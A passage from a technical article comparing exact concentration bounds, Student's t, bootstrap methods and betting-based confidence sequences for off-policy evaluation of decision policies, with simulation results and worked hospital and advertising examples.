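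$$|\hat\mu_{\text C}-\mu| \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n-2\log(2/\delta)}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. In large samples, this is practically the same width as the standard bound for data with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

The limit on the variance has to come from outside the data, but in off-policy evaluation the analyst can sometimes compute one from the two policies alone. Returns are at most 1, so the second moment of an importance-weighted return is at most that of the weight. After $T$ steps, the weight's second moment is at most $M^T$, where $M$ is the largest value of $\sum_a \pi_e(a\mid s)^2/\pi_b(a\mid s)$ over all situations $s$. In the 20-step example with the 0.9 policy, the standard deviation is therefore at most 141, while the range is 127,482.

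| Method | Half-width at δ = 0.05 | Trajectories for a half-width of 0.5, 20-step example |
|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | $4.5\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ | 1.6 million |
| Median of means | $9.8\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ | 7.6 million |
| Catoni | $2.7\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ | 585,000 |

With these constants, median of means beats Chebyshev only when δ is below about 0.006. The collapsed-tail bound needed 390,000 trajectories for a lower bound of 0.5. Catoni's method needs more, but it also gives an upper bound.

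The limit is much less useful in mountain car. A ratio of just under 3 at each step guarantees only that the standard deviation is below about 50,000, so Catoni's half-width with 100,000 trajectories would be more than 400.

If the variance is infinite, a bound can instead rely on a known limit on a lower moment. In *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*, Wang and Ramdas (2023) explain that with a known limit on the central moment of order $p$, for $p$ between 1 and 2, the interval's width shrinks in proportion to $n^{-(p-1)/p}$. At $p=1.5$, ten times as much data makes the interval only 2.2 times as narrow. They describe such a limit as the minimum requirement, which is true for data that can take any value, positive or negative.

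### Weights that must average 1

General-purpose inequalities don't use the facts that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that importance weights average 1. If the analyst recodes each return $G$ as $1-G$ before weighting, as in the harm example, the mean of $w(1-G)$ is $1-\mu$, so a lower bound on that mean gives an upper bound on $\mu$. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses this to bound a policy's value from both sides when the largest possible weight is unknown or infinite. The paper studies problems with one decision at a time, but the identity also holds for whole trajectories.

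The argument that ruled out upper bounds no longer applies when the weights are known to average 1, because a sample average well below 1 is a sign that the sample lacks important trajectories. In *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021) test each candidate value $v$ by checking whether the data are compatible with weights that average 1 and weighted returns that average $v$.

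### Actions the behavior policy never takes

If the behavior policy never takes some of the evaluation policy's actions, the weights average less than 1. Lower bounds survive this, as noted earlier, and Thomas and colleagues give the proof. Summing only over the trajectories that the behavior policy can produce gives

$$\mathbb{E}_b[wG] = \sum_{\tau:\,p_b(\tau)>0} p_e(\tau)\,G(\tau) \;\le\; \sum_\tau p_e(\tau)\,G(\tau) = \mu.$$

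The inequality holds because the missing terms cannot be negative.

An upper bound on the mean of the importance-weighted returns lacks this protection, because it may lie below μ no matter how large the sample or how accurate the range or variance limit. An upper bound obtained by recoding $G$ as $1-G$ remains valid, because $w(1-G)$ is also nonnegative and the same inequality applies to it. The test by Karampatziakis and colleagues lacks this protection because it assumes that the weights average exactly 1.

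Waudby-Smith and colleagues assume that no actions are missing in this way, noting that estimation and inference are not possible in general without this assumption. Suppose an evaluation policy gives half of all patients a drug that the behavior policy never used, and the other half have an average return of 0.8. The importance-weighted returns then average 0.4, and the recoded ones average 0.1. With unlimited data, the best lower bound is 0.4 and the upper bound from recoding is 0.9, and the true value could be anywhere between them, depending on how well the drug works. An upper bound computed directly from the importance-weighted returns would approach 0.4, which is too low unless every patient who takes the drug has a return of 0.

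## How often is each bound wrong in experiments, and how wide is it?

The exact bounds have a proven error rate of at most δ, but the actual rate could be far lower. No theorem limits the t-bound's error rate on these returns. Researchers measure the actual rates by simulating many data sets from a problem whose true mean they know and counting how often the lower bound exceeds that mean.

The main direct comparison of the t-bound with concentration bounds, by Thomas and coauthors in 2015, measured errors only for lower bounds. Most of the 2026 measurements are of two-sided intervals.

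### A gamma distribution with mild skewness

Thomas and colleagues drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, which has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 71. They tested three 95% lower bounds on the mean, with 100,000 trials. The collapsed-tail bound never exceeded the true mean. The t-bound was wrong less than 5% of the time in small samples, rising toward 5% as the samples grew, as the skewness formula predicts. The third bound came from the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how the sample mean varies and adjusts for bias and skewness. It was wrong about 5% of the time at every sample size.

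In the dissertation, Thomas repeated the simulation with a million trials and added Anderson's bound, which was never wrong either. This time Thomas describes BCa's error rate as above 5%, though close to it for most sample sizes. Chance probably doesn't explain the different descriptions, because the standard error of a 5% error rate is 0.07 percentage points with 100,000 trials and 0.02 with a million. The dissertation did include samples as small as five, which leave a bootstrap little data to resample.

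Neither work reports how far the bounds fell below the mean of 100, but the formulas give typical values:

| 95% lower bound (true mean 100) | 20 values | 2,000 values |
|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 73 | 97 |
| Anderson | 44 | 90 |
| Collapsed upper tail, with 1/5 of the data choosing the threshold | 9 | 93 |

With 20 values, the guarantee costs most of the bound. With 2,000, the collapsed-tail bound is only about 4% below the t-bound.

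This gamma distribution has a skewness of only 1.41 and finite moments of every order, so it is a much easier case than real importance-weighted returns usually are. On 1,000 of the 20-step weights with the 0.9 policy, the t-test's lower bound is almost never wrong, so it would look nearly as conservative as the concentration bounds do here. Neither simulation tested upper bounds.

### Navigation, mountain car and advertising

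Thomas also tested the bounds on simulated decision problems, using 10 to 10,000 trajectories and running 100 trials at each sample size. Most of the bounds used per-decision importance sampling, which multiplies each reward only by the action ratios up to that step, since later actions cannot affect an earlier reward. The collapsed-tail bound requires values that cannot be negative, so Thomas derived a version that meets this requirement. Its mean squared error was typically 1.5 to 15 times lower than that of ordinary importance sampling.

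The navigation task had five policies, and each test used data from one policy to evaluate the next better or next worse one. In mountain car, the behavior policy took an average of 28 steps to reach the goal and the evaluation policy took 7. The advertising simulator followed each user for 10 visits to a website, and the evaluation policy earned about 15% more clicks than the behavior policy.

The error rates were similar in all three problems. The exact bounds were almost never wrong. The t-bound was wrong about 5% of the time, and sometimes more often, as was BCa with per-decision weights. Thomas therefore treats δ as a target error rate for these two methods instead of an upper limit.

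An error rate of about 5% seems to contradict the finding that the t-test's lower bound is conservative under a heavy upper tail. The tails may have been lighter here, since per-decision weighting shortens them and the navigation tests compared neighboring policies. Also, 100 trials are too few to rule out a conservative bound, because one with a true error rate of 2.5% would show five or more errors about one time in ten.

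For the same reason, an observed error rate slightly above 5% is only weak evidence that a bound's true error rate exceeds 5%. If the true rate is exactly 5%, 100 trials will produce between one and nine errors with 97% probability. Among 20 independent sets of 100 trials, the chance that at least one set has ten or more errors is 43%. Zero errors in 100 trials rules out only error rates above about 3%.

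A larger simulation supports the finding that exact bounds are rarely wrong. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (Bourigault and Bourigault, 2026) studies how to certify from old data that a new policy will keep, say, 99% of requests within a budget. This requires an upper bound on the mean of a score that is 1 when a request exceeds the budget and 0 otherwise. The simulation tested empirical Bernstein and other general-purpose bounds with δ = 0.05 and 2,000 repetitions per sample size. These bounds wrongly certified the policy in at most 1.1% of repetitions.

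### Which bounds were tightest?

The ranking by width was nearly the same in all of Thomas's problems. BCa with a weighted estimator gave the highest lower bounds, followed by BCa with per-decision weights and then the t-bound. The collapsed-tail bound was the tightest exact bound except in some cases with few trajectories, where Anderson's bound was tighter but both were too loose to be useful. Thomas suggests computing both at δ/2 and keeping the higher, which preserves the guarantee.

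The clipping method of Bottou and colleagues did worse than the collapsed-tail bound in every navigation test, even when both used ordinary importance sampling. It was no tighter in these tests, and because it is only approximate, it lacks the collapsed-tail bound's guarantee.

Hoeffding's inequality, empirical Bernstein and a median-of-means bound, which all depend on the range, were useless in the navigation task because they never rose above zero. Thomas had to extend the plot down to $-6\times10^{58}$ to show them for one pair of policies, but only to −50,000 for another. The task and the trajectory length were the same for both pairs, so the difference comes from how large the action ratios could be.

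Thomas tested the collapsed-tail bound, the best of the exact bounds, on an advertising problem with a realistic amount of data. He generated 100,000 trajectories, 90% from the behavior policy and 10% from a policy that chose advertisements at random. The evaluation policy's true click rate was 0.00496, and the lower bound on it was 0.00447. The behavior policy's rate was 0.00432, so the bound certified an improvement of about 3%, roughly a quarter of the real one.

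The earlier advertising experiment needed 2 million trajectories to certify any improvement, but it used 20-step trajectories and ordinary importance sampling. The two experiments also used data from different companies, so we can't tell how much of the reduction in data came from the shorter trajectories.

Exact bounds have also become tighter since 2015. According to *STaR-Bets* (2025), a bound built on a betting strategy is competitive in width with the t-test for values between 0 and 1.

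How the analyst scores outcomes can matter more than the choice of inequality. Suppose the evaluation policy always takes an action that the behavior policy takes with probability $1/W$, and the action causes harm a fraction $u$ of the time. The weighted harm then has a second moment of $Wu$, but if the analyst scores 1 minus harm instead, the second moment is $W(1-u)$. If harm occurs 1% of the time, scoring 1 minus harm makes the variance about 99 times as large.

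Bourigault and Bourigault prove that a certificate based only on the weighted values of 1 minus harm needs more data by about this factor, whichever inequality the analyst uses. The rare action here is usually harmless, unlike in the earlier hospital example, so weighting the harm directly and computing an upper bound from the known range is much better.

### A lower bound on the wrong policy

BCa gave the tightest bounds when Thomas combined it with a form of weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories:

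$$\hat\mu_{\text{W}} = \frac{\sum_i w_iG_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

This estimate has much lower variance, but it is biased toward the behavior policy's expected return. With a single trajectory, the weight cancels, so the estimate is that trajectory's return under the behavior policy. The bias shrinks as the number of trajectories grows.

The weighted estimator's bias makes the lower bound safer when the evaluation policy is better than the behavior policy, but raises the bound when the evaluation policy is worse. In the two navigation tests where it was worse, BCa with the weighted estimator had error rates far above 5% when there were few trajectories. For one pair of policies, even the average of its lower bounds was above the true expected return. With more trajectories, its error rates fell to about those of the t-bound and ordinary BCa.

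In the hospital example, the bootstrap's lower bound can be twice the true value. If the score is 1 minus harm, the expected return is 0.999 under the behavior policy and 0.5 under the evaluation policy. In the 37% of samples that lack the harmful action, every return is 1 and every weight is the same, so the weighted estimate is 1 for the sample and for every resample. The bootstrap's lower bound is therefore also 1. Ordinary importance sampling gives 0.5005 from the same sample because it does not divide by the low average weight.

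*Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) reports a related problem with two-sided bootstrap intervals in tasks with one decision at a time. The intervals were biased, so their coverage closely followed the accuracy of the point estimate.

Thomas argues that this kind of error is often harmless. Suppose the hospital deploys a new policy only if its lower bound exceeds the current policy's performance. If the bound is above the new policy's expected return but below the current policy's, the hospital does not deploy the new policy. Thomas therefore also counted severe errors, where the lower bound exceeds the expected returns of both policies. BCa's severe error rate remained reasonable in both tests.

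This defense depends on the threshold. If the hospital would accept a cheaper treatment with an expected return of only 0.8, the ordinary error rate is the one that matters, because a bound between 0.8 and the current policy's performance would be enough for the hospital to deploy a bad policy.

It also assumes that the bootstrap gives a valid lower bound on the behavior policy's own return, which isn't always true. In the hospital example, the bound of 1 also exceeds the behavior policy's return of 0.999, so each of these errors is severe and would lead the hospital to replace a policy that harms one patient in 1,000 with one that harms half of them.

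### How much data does it take to improve a policy?

The experiments so far used an evaluation policy fixed in advance. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues instead let an algorithm search for a policy that could pass the test. The algorithm uses 1/5 of the trajectories to choose one candidate and the other 4/5 to compute a lower bound on that candidate's performance. It returns the candidate only if the bound is at least as high as the initial policy's estimated performance.

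Keeping the test data separate matters because each additional policy tested on the same data adds a chance of error. With two policies, the error rate can reach 2δ.

On mountain car, with 100 trials at each sample size, the collapsed-tail bound produced an improvement with 900 trajectories. The BCa bootstrap did so with as few as 50, and the t-bound needed a number in between. With 5,000 trajectories, all three led to an optimal policy.

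Fifty trajectories were too few for the concentration bound, and the algorithm never changed the policy in 100 trials at this sample size. The test set has 40 of these trajectories, two of which are used to choose the bound's threshold. Even at the lowest threshold allowed, the range term, which the t-test and BCa lack, subtracts 0.23 from an average return of at most 1, and the variance term subtracts a further amount.

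The concentration bound required 400 trajectories instead of 900 when the algorithm searched only mixtures of the initial policy and a new one, and chose the mixing proportion by cross-validation. Thomas and colleagues introduced this restriction to prevent overfitting, but it also limits the weights. If the initial policy takes an action 40% of the time, a half-and-half mixture takes it at most 70% of the time. This lowers the largest ratio for that action from 2.5 to 1.75, and the largest product of such ratios over 20 steps from about 91 million to about 73,000.

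These requirements are far smaller than the 100,000 trajectories in the earlier mountain-car comparison, where the collapsed-tail bound was 0.154 for a policy with an estimated return of 0.191. A search can favor policies that can be evaluated well with the available data, and the bound only has to exceed the initial policy's performance, which the best policies far exceed. An analyst who needs to evaluate one particular policy has neither advantage.

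Thomas and colleagues then ran the algorithm repeatedly, using each policy that passed to collect more data. On mountain car, each batch had 50 trajectories, so no method could succeed with fewer than 50. With 200 trajectories, the t-test and BCa reached average returns between 0.7 and 0.86, compared with about 0.6 from a single search. Data from the better policies were more informative about even better ones.

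The repeated version reuses old test data in later tests, although those data influenced which policies came next. As a result, even the concentration bound is no longer exact after the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues expected the bias to be small compared with the slack in the bound.

In the navigation and advertising problems, the algorithm never declared a policy safe when that policy was worse than the initial one. On mountain car, it did so less than 0.6% of the time with every bound, well below the allowed 5%.

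But these low rates are only weak evidence that the bounds are reliable. A bound can cause this error only if the candidate is worse than the initial policy, and the search is designed to find better ones. For example, if one candidate in ten were worse and the bound wrongly passed 5% of those, the observed error rate would be 0.5%, but it would be 5% if every candidate were worse. The advertising result also comes from only 10 trials.

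### Coverage of two-sided intervals in 2026

A 95% two-sided interval normally allows an error rate of 2.5% at each end. With a long right tail, most misses should occur because the upper end is too low, so poor coverage does not mean the lower end is unreliable. The two studies below report only total coverage, and neither evaluates Student's t-test.

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) studies rules that treat a fixed share of a population, such as the 20% of customers most likely to respond to an offer. Each trajectory is a single decision, and the behavior policy takes every action with probability at least 0.02, so no weight exceeds 50. Li computed 95% percentile-bootstrap intervals, whose endpoints are percentiles of the resampled estimates, and compared 2,160 intervals per estimator with the known true values.

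The table gives coverage for behavior policies at three levels of similarity to the evaluation policy. The outcome model predicts each person's result without using weights, and the doubly robust estimator adds a weighted correction to that prediction.

| Estimator | Behavior policy built from the same score | Built from another candidate's score | Built from an unrelated score |
|---|---|---|---|
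| Importance weighting | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Weighted importance sampling | 99% | 99% | 96% |
| Doubly robust | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Outcome model alone | 91% | 90% | 87% |

For importance weighting, coverage fell to 89%, below the 95% target, when the behavior policy was unrelated to the evaluation policy and was the least random of the three versions that Li tested. Every weight was capped at 50, and the largest weight in a typical sample reached that cap. The 89% figure comes from about 240 intervals, so random error of about two percentage points could not explain the shortfall alone, although the intervals are not fully independent. The result is worrying because long trajectories produce much more extreme weights.

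Weighted importance sampling had higher coverage because its intervals were wider, with a median width of 20% of the policy's value, compared with 12% for the outcome model. The outcome model's intervals were too narrow because they left out the uncertainty from fitting the model.

All of these figures apply only when the analyst knows the behavior policy's probabilities exactly. When Li estimated them from the data, importance weighting was off by more than 10% in 37% to 63% of test settings, depending on the model used, compared with 6% when the probabilities were known. No interval or bound computed from incorrect weights can be relied on to correct for this kind of error.

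Yao and Tikhonov (2026), in *Post-stratified importance sampling*, test intervals under much heavier tails, but for Bayesian computation rather than policies. They drew 10,000 points from a 32-dimensional normal distribution and reweighted them to estimate a mean under a wider one. When the wider distribution's standard deviation was 15% larger, the weights had a tail index of 4 and the usual intervals had roughly the right coverage. When it was twice as large, the weights had a tail index of 1.33 and infinite variance, and the same intervals were "severely overconfident". Smoothing the largest weights with a fitted Pareto distribution did not fix this. The paper's own method, which models the distribution of the weights and the average outcome at each weight, had close to the right coverage.

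Skewness does not explain this failure, because the quantity being averaged was symmetric around zero. A likelier cause is the standard error of the weighted estimator, which for a weighted average of values $h_i$ is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2(h_i-\hat\mu_{\text W})^2}}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If one weight is far larger than all the others, the estimate $\hat\mu_{\text W}$ is almost equal to that observation's value. The observation's deviation from the estimate is then close to zero, and so is the standard error, even though the estimate depends almost entirely on one observation.

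In the ordinary t-test, the standard error rises with the mean, which keeps the lower bound low. Weighted importance sampling with its own standard error lacks this protection, so if the dominant trajectory has a high return, the lower bound will be high too.

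## Do bootstrap and newer exact bounds remove the choice?

In Thomas's experiments, the BCa bootstrap gave the highest lower bounds but had no guarantee, while the exact bounds had a guarantee but needed more data. Newer bootstraps bring the actual error rate closer to δ, and newer bounds based on betting keep the guarantee and are tighter than earlier exact bounds. For lower bounds on nonnegative returns, betting comes close to making the t-test unnecessary, but the bootstrap doesn't because it uses only the sampled values.

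### What resampling can correct

The bootstrap treats the sample as the whole population. A computer draws $n$ values from the sample with replacement, so some values appear several times and others not at all. It repeats this a few thousand times and uses the variation between these resamples to estimate the variation between real samples.

The bootstrap-t keeps the t-statistic but replaces Student's quantiles. For each resample, with mean $\bar X^*$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma^*$, the computer calculates

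$$t^* = \frac{\sqrt n\,(\bar X^*-\bar X)}{\hat\sigma^*}.$$

The lower bound is then $\bar X - q^*\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the original sample (dividing by $n$) and $q^*$ is the $1-\delta$ quantile of the $t^*$. If the sample has a long right tail, resamples that miss its largest values have a low mean and a low standard deviation. The $t^*$ therefore have a long left tail, as the true t-statistic does, and both bounds move up.

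BCa uses percentiles of the resampled means directly, but adjusts which percentiles it takes. For a lower bound, it replaces the percentile δ by

$$\tilde\delta = \Phi\!\left(z_0+\frac{z_0+z_\delta}{1-a(z_0+z_\delta)}\right),$$

$$a=\frac{\sum_i (X_i-\bar X)^3}{6\left(\sum_i (X_i-\bar X)^2\right)^{3/2}}.$$

The bias correction $z_0$ is the normal quantile of the share of resampled means below $\bar X$. The acceleration $a$ is the sample skewness divided by $6\sqrt n$. For 100 values with a sample skewness of 2, both are about 0.033. BCa's lower bound is then roughly the 6.7th percentile instead of the 5th, and its upper bound is roughly the 96.5th instead of the 95th.

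When enough moments are finite, both methods have one-sided coverage error of order $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for Student's t. For a lower bound on skewed returns, this improvement removes some of the t-test's accidental conservatism. In the example where the action with weight 500 appears once in a thousand trajectories, the true mean is 0.5 if the score measures benefit. If the action occurs four times in a sample of 1,000, the t-test's lower bound is 0.36, which is correct, but the bootstrap-t's is about 0.59, which is above the true mean. The bootstrap-t is wrong in 1.9% of samples and the t-test in 0.4%. Both rates are below the allowed 5%, so both methods are more conservative than necessary, but the bootstrap-t is less so.

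Resampling cannot correct the upper bound when the action is absent from the sample, because it is then absent from every resample too. All the values are zero, and both bootstraps give an upper bound of 0, as the t-test does. The bootstraps are therefore wrong in the same 37% of samples as the t-test, however many resamples the computer draws.

If the action occurs once, 37% of resamples omit it. Each of those has a standard deviation of zero, so $t^*$ is minus infinity and the bootstrap-t's upper bound is infinite. An infinite bound is correct, but it can't support a decision. Owen notes that this problem is negligible for continuous data in all but the smallest samples and much more common when many values are tied. Importance-weighted returns often include many exact zeros, so the problem can persist in samples of a thousand.

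### Small samples of skewed and symmetric data

In August 2025, Owen compared bootstrap intervals with Student's t on samples of 2 to 20 values, using 10,000 simulated samples of each size. The table shows nominal 95% two-sided intervals computed from ten values drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1.

| Method | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap-t | 94.2% | 1.87 |
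| Bootstrap-t with beta weights | 93.1% | 1.52 |
| Student's t | 90.0% | 1.33 |
| BCa | 87.7% | 1.17 |

The second row is Owen's own proposal. It gives every value a random positive weight from a beta distribution concentrated near zero, instead of drawing values with replacement. No value drops out completely, so the interval is never infinite, and the method keeps the error of order $1/n$.

BCa does worse than Student's t here, although in large samples its one-sided error shrinks faster. One reason is that a BCa interval can't extend beyond the smallest and largest values in the sample. With ten values and a long right tail, the upper end often needs to be higher than the largest value.

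The ranking of methods by coverage depends on the shape of the data. For normal data, Student's t is exact, and its simulated coverage with four values was 95.2%, against 94.0% for the beta-weighted bootstrap. BCa fell well short of 95%. On symmetric data with heavy tails (a t distribution with four degrees of freedom), Student's t was the best method by far, and BCa barely exceeded 90% with 20 values. On log-normal data with a skewness of 6.2, both Student's t and BCa fell far short of 95%. In an earlier study by Owen, no bootstrap got much above 90% with 20 such values.

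Owen also cites a 2023 study in which L'Ecuyer and colleagues compared confidence interval methods on 2,400 numerical integration problems. The estimates in these problems tend to be nearly symmetric but heavy-tailed. The study counted a method as failing a problem if its nominal 95% interval covered the true value fewer than 927 times in 1,000. The simple percentile bootstrap failed 1,698 problems, the bootstrap-t failed 81 and Student's t failed 3.

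The bootstrap isn't generally a safer default than the t-test. Owen concludes that BCa is unsuitable for small samples. This is consistent with Thomas's favorable results, because Thomas tested only lower bounds, mostly with more data, and the problems caused by long right tails mostly affect upper bounds. Neither set of experiments used weights as extreme as those in the 20-step example with the 0.9 policy, and no theorem limits the bootstrap's error rate on such weights.

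### Betting against a candidate mean

Betting bounds start from a different idea. If someone could make a lot of money by betting that the mean is not $m$, then the mean is probably not $m$. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, turn this into a bound:

1. For each candidate mean $m$, an imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each observation $X_i$, the bettor chooses a stake $\lambda_i$, using only the earlier observations.
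3. The observation multiplies the wealth by $1+\lambda_i(X_i-m)$.
4. The analyst rejects $m$ once the wealth reaches $1/\delta$, which is 20 for a 95% bound.

After $n$ observations, the wealth is

$$K_n(m)=\prod_{i=1}^n\big(1+\lambda_i(X_i-m)\big).$$

A positive stake is a bet that the true mean is above $m$. If $m=0.2$ and the stake is 2, a return of 0.7 doubles the wealth, and a return of 0 multiplies it by 0.6. If returns average more than 0.2, a small enough stake makes the wealth grow exponentially. The lower bound is the smallest candidate $m$ that such bets have not rejected.

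If $m$ is the true mean, each multiplier has an expected value of 1 given the past, whatever the stake. The stakes are also small enough that the wealth cannot become negative. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ is therefore at most $\delta$. The bound is wrong only if the wealth reaches that level in the game for the true mean, so its error rate is at most $\delta$.

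This guarantee is stronger than that of an ordinary confidence bound because all the bounds, one after each observation, hold simultaneously with probability at least 95%. Such a series is called a confidence sequence. A hospital can therefore recompute the bound every morning and deploy the new policy as soon as the bound passes the threshold. With a t-bound, each recomputation adds a chance of error, and a t-bound recomputed indefinitely would almost certainly be wrong at some point, even with normal data.

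The argument also holds for dependent data, as long as each observation has mean $\mu$ given the earlier ones. The behavior policy may therefore change in response to earlier data, provided the analyst computes the importance weights from the action probabilities it used at each step. The evaluation policy still has to be fixed in advance.

The range matters only when the stake is negative. If returns are nonnegative, a positive stake of at most $1/m$ can never make the bettor's wealth negative, however large the returns are. The wealth is then the same product that gave a lower bound from nonnegativity alone, with $\lambda=t/m$. To reject candidates that are too high, the bettor needs negative stakes, and a huge return would then wipe out the wealth. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas assume values between 0 and 1. For returns between 0 and $b$, a negative stake can be no larger than $1/(b-m)$ in size.

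### Is a betting bound wider than the t-bound?

When the data are only mildly skewed, the answer is yes. For small stakes, the logarithm of each multiplier is approximately $\lambda(X_i-m)-\lambda^2(X_i-m)^2/2$. Summing over the sample and choosing the best constant stake gives, for $m$ near $\bar X$,

$$\ln K_n(m)\approx\frac{n(\bar X-m)^2}{2s^2}.$$

Setting this equal to $\ln(1/\delta)$ with δ = 0.05 gives a lower bound of $\bar X-2.45\,s/\sqrt n$. The t-bound subtracts only 1.65 standard errors, so the betting bound needs about 2.2 times as much data for the same width. Empirical Bernstein needs about 2.7 times as much.

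Waudby-Smith and Ramdas prove the corresponding two-sided limit for their simpler closed-form interval. In simulations, their betting intervals were much narrower than the older exact ones, but their theory didn't explain why. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out this gap and studies how narrow any exact interval can be.

With rare large weights, the comparison can reverse. In the 20-step example with the 0.9 policy, the true mean is 1. By direct calculation, the lower t-bound needs roughly 80,000 trajectories to reach 0.5 in half of all samples. A betting bound with a well-chosen stake, which is exact, needs roughly 55,000, and the collapsed-tail bound needs about 390,000.

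This is because the t-test handles large values badly even when it is conservative. At the best stake against $m=0.5$, about 0.0005, a trajectory with 19 As multiplies the wealth by about 8, and one with 20 As multiplies it by 66. Both are strong evidence for a higher mean, but the logarithm of the wealth grows slowly enough that neither dominates the result. In the t-test, a single trajectory with 20 As in a sample of 80,000 raises the mean by 1.6 and the standard error by almost as much, so this very good result pushes the lower bound below zero.

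The figure of 55,000 assumes a nearly ideal stake. Under Zhu and Duchi's result, an analyst who wants a lower bound from a fixed sample can pick the best stake after seeing the data. An analyst who wants to monitor the bound continuously has to learn the stake as the data arrive, which takes more data. Continuous monitoring also gives a looser bound in large samples, because the width of the usual confidence sequences shrinks like $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

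When stakes depend on earlier observations, the bound depends on the order of the data. Shuffling the records until the bound looks good would invalidate it. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest averaging the wealth over many random orders, which is valid for independent data and a fixed sample size. Betting also generally requires the individual records. Bourigault and Bourigault show that an empirical Bernstein bound on how often outcomes exceed a budget can be computed from a log that keeps only a few totals, including the sums of the weights and squared weights.

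### Betting on the weights as well

Importance weights have a known mean of 1, and an off-policy bettor can use this. In *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas place two bets on each observation. For a weight $w_i$, a return $G_i$ and a candidate value $v$, the wealth is

$$K_n(v)=\prod_{i=1}^n\big(1+\lambda_{1,i}(w_i-1)+\lambda_{2,i}(w_iG_i-v)\big).$$

If $v$ is the true value, both brackets have mean zero, so the game is fair. A bet on $w_i-1$ alone cannot make money in the long run because the weights have mean 1. It is useful because it can offset gains and losses in the other bet that come only from an unusual sample of weights.

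When $\lambda_1=-\lambda_2$, the multiplier becomes $1+\lambda_1\big(w_i(1-G_i)-(1-v)\big)$, which is a bet on the recoded score $1-G$. The two-part bet therefore includes recoding as a special case, and it can also mix the two ways of scoring.

In the hospital example, this kind of bet gives an exact upper bound almost as low as the t-test's. Suppose the harmful action is absent from 1,000 trajectories, so every recoded value is 0.5005. Staking everything on a recoded mean above $m$ multiplies the wealth by $0.5005/m$ for each trajectory. The wealth reaches 20 for every $m$ up to 0.499, which gives an upper bound on expected harm of 0.501. Hoeffding's inequality gave 0.519 from the same recoded data. The t-test gave 0.4995, which is too low, because the true value is 0.5.

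Karampatziakis and colleagues tested coverage on 1,000 simulated problems, each with 100,000 observations and weights of up to 100. The error rate of their confidence sequence approached the allowed 5% from below, while a version without the separate bet on $w-1$ stayed more conservative. Their fast algorithm took 32 seconds for 500,000 observations, compared with about three hours for a version that chose separate bets for each of 200 candidate values. The fast algorithm's confidence sequences were slightly wider in most tests, with a larger gap in the hardest one.

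They then used the method to decide when to replace one classifier of handwritten digits with a better one. The new classifier was more accurate by about 0.17, and the old one chose actions with enough randomness to keep every weight at or below 100. At 99% confidence, the confidence sequence established the improvement after 657 observations from the old classifier. A direct trial of both classifiers needed only 440 observations, 220 from each, but it would have given half the users decisions from a classifier not yet shown to be better.

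A prediction of each action's reward can tighten the bound further. The analyst subtracts a correction, computed from the prediction and the weight, that has mean zero even if the prediction is wrong. In the digit experiment, this raised the lower bound much higher but made the upper bound somewhat looser. Splitting the initial wealth between the versions with and without the correction made each bound nearly as tight as the better version's.

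These experiments have one decision per trajectory, and the method assumes that the analyst knows the largest possible weight. This maximum mainly restricts bets that lose when a large weight appears. Waudby-Smith and colleagues don't need it because they bet only on $wG$ and $w(1-G)$. When the paper appeared, no one had proved how fast the two-part confidence sequence narrows, so only simulations supported its width.

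### Lower bounds when the variance is infinite

Most betting methods set their stakes by approximating the logarithm of the wealth with a square, as in the width calculation above. When the variance is infinite, the sum of the squares grows faster than the sample size, and a bound built on it may never converge. Mineiro uses the exact logarithm instead, which grows so slowly that even an enormous observation has little effect. The lower bound described earlier therefore still converges to the true mean, as long as some moment of order above 1 is finite.

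Mineiro's construction also handles a mean that changes over time. The bettor makes a prediction $\hat X_i$ before each observation and bets on whether the observation exceeds it. The bound then applies to the average of the means so far. For a hospital whose patients change from season to season, this is more useful than a bound that assumes a fixed mean.

In a simulation with infinite-variance weights, one huge weight arrived at around 100,000 observations and completely reset an older type of bound, an empirical Bernstein confidence sequence. Such resets would recur forever, while Mineiro's bound kept converging. The effect was milder with 20 actions and bounded weights, where the largest weight arrived after about 100 observations and visibly lowered the empirical Bernstein bound but not Mineiro's.

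Mineiro did not include a t-bound, but a single dominant value would push it below zero, as it does the empirical Bernstein bound. So for this kind of data, an exact lower bound is safer and more informative than the t-test.

Mineiro's convergence result applies only to an idealized bound that averages over infinitely many stakes. For the version that a computer can run quickly, Mineiro proves only that the error rate is at most δ and relies on simulations for the rest.

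### An exact bound for weighted importance sampling

With weighted importance sampling, the bootstrap's lower bound can be far too high. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derive an exact lower bound for the same estimator. With probability at least $1-2e^{-x}$, for $x \ge 2$,

$$\mu\ \ge\ B\,(\hat\mu_{\text W}-\varepsilon)-\sqrt{\frac{x}{2n}},$$

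where negative values count as zero. For δ = 0.05, $x$ is 3.7. The three corrections cover different sources of error:

- $\varepsilon$ covers the randomness of the actions. It measures how much weight a single trajectory could carry if the behavior policy chose its action again.
- $B$, which is at most 1, covers the estimator's bias toward the behavior policy. It equals 1 if the two policies are the same and shrinks as they diverge.
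- The last term covers the randomness in which patients or users appear in the data.

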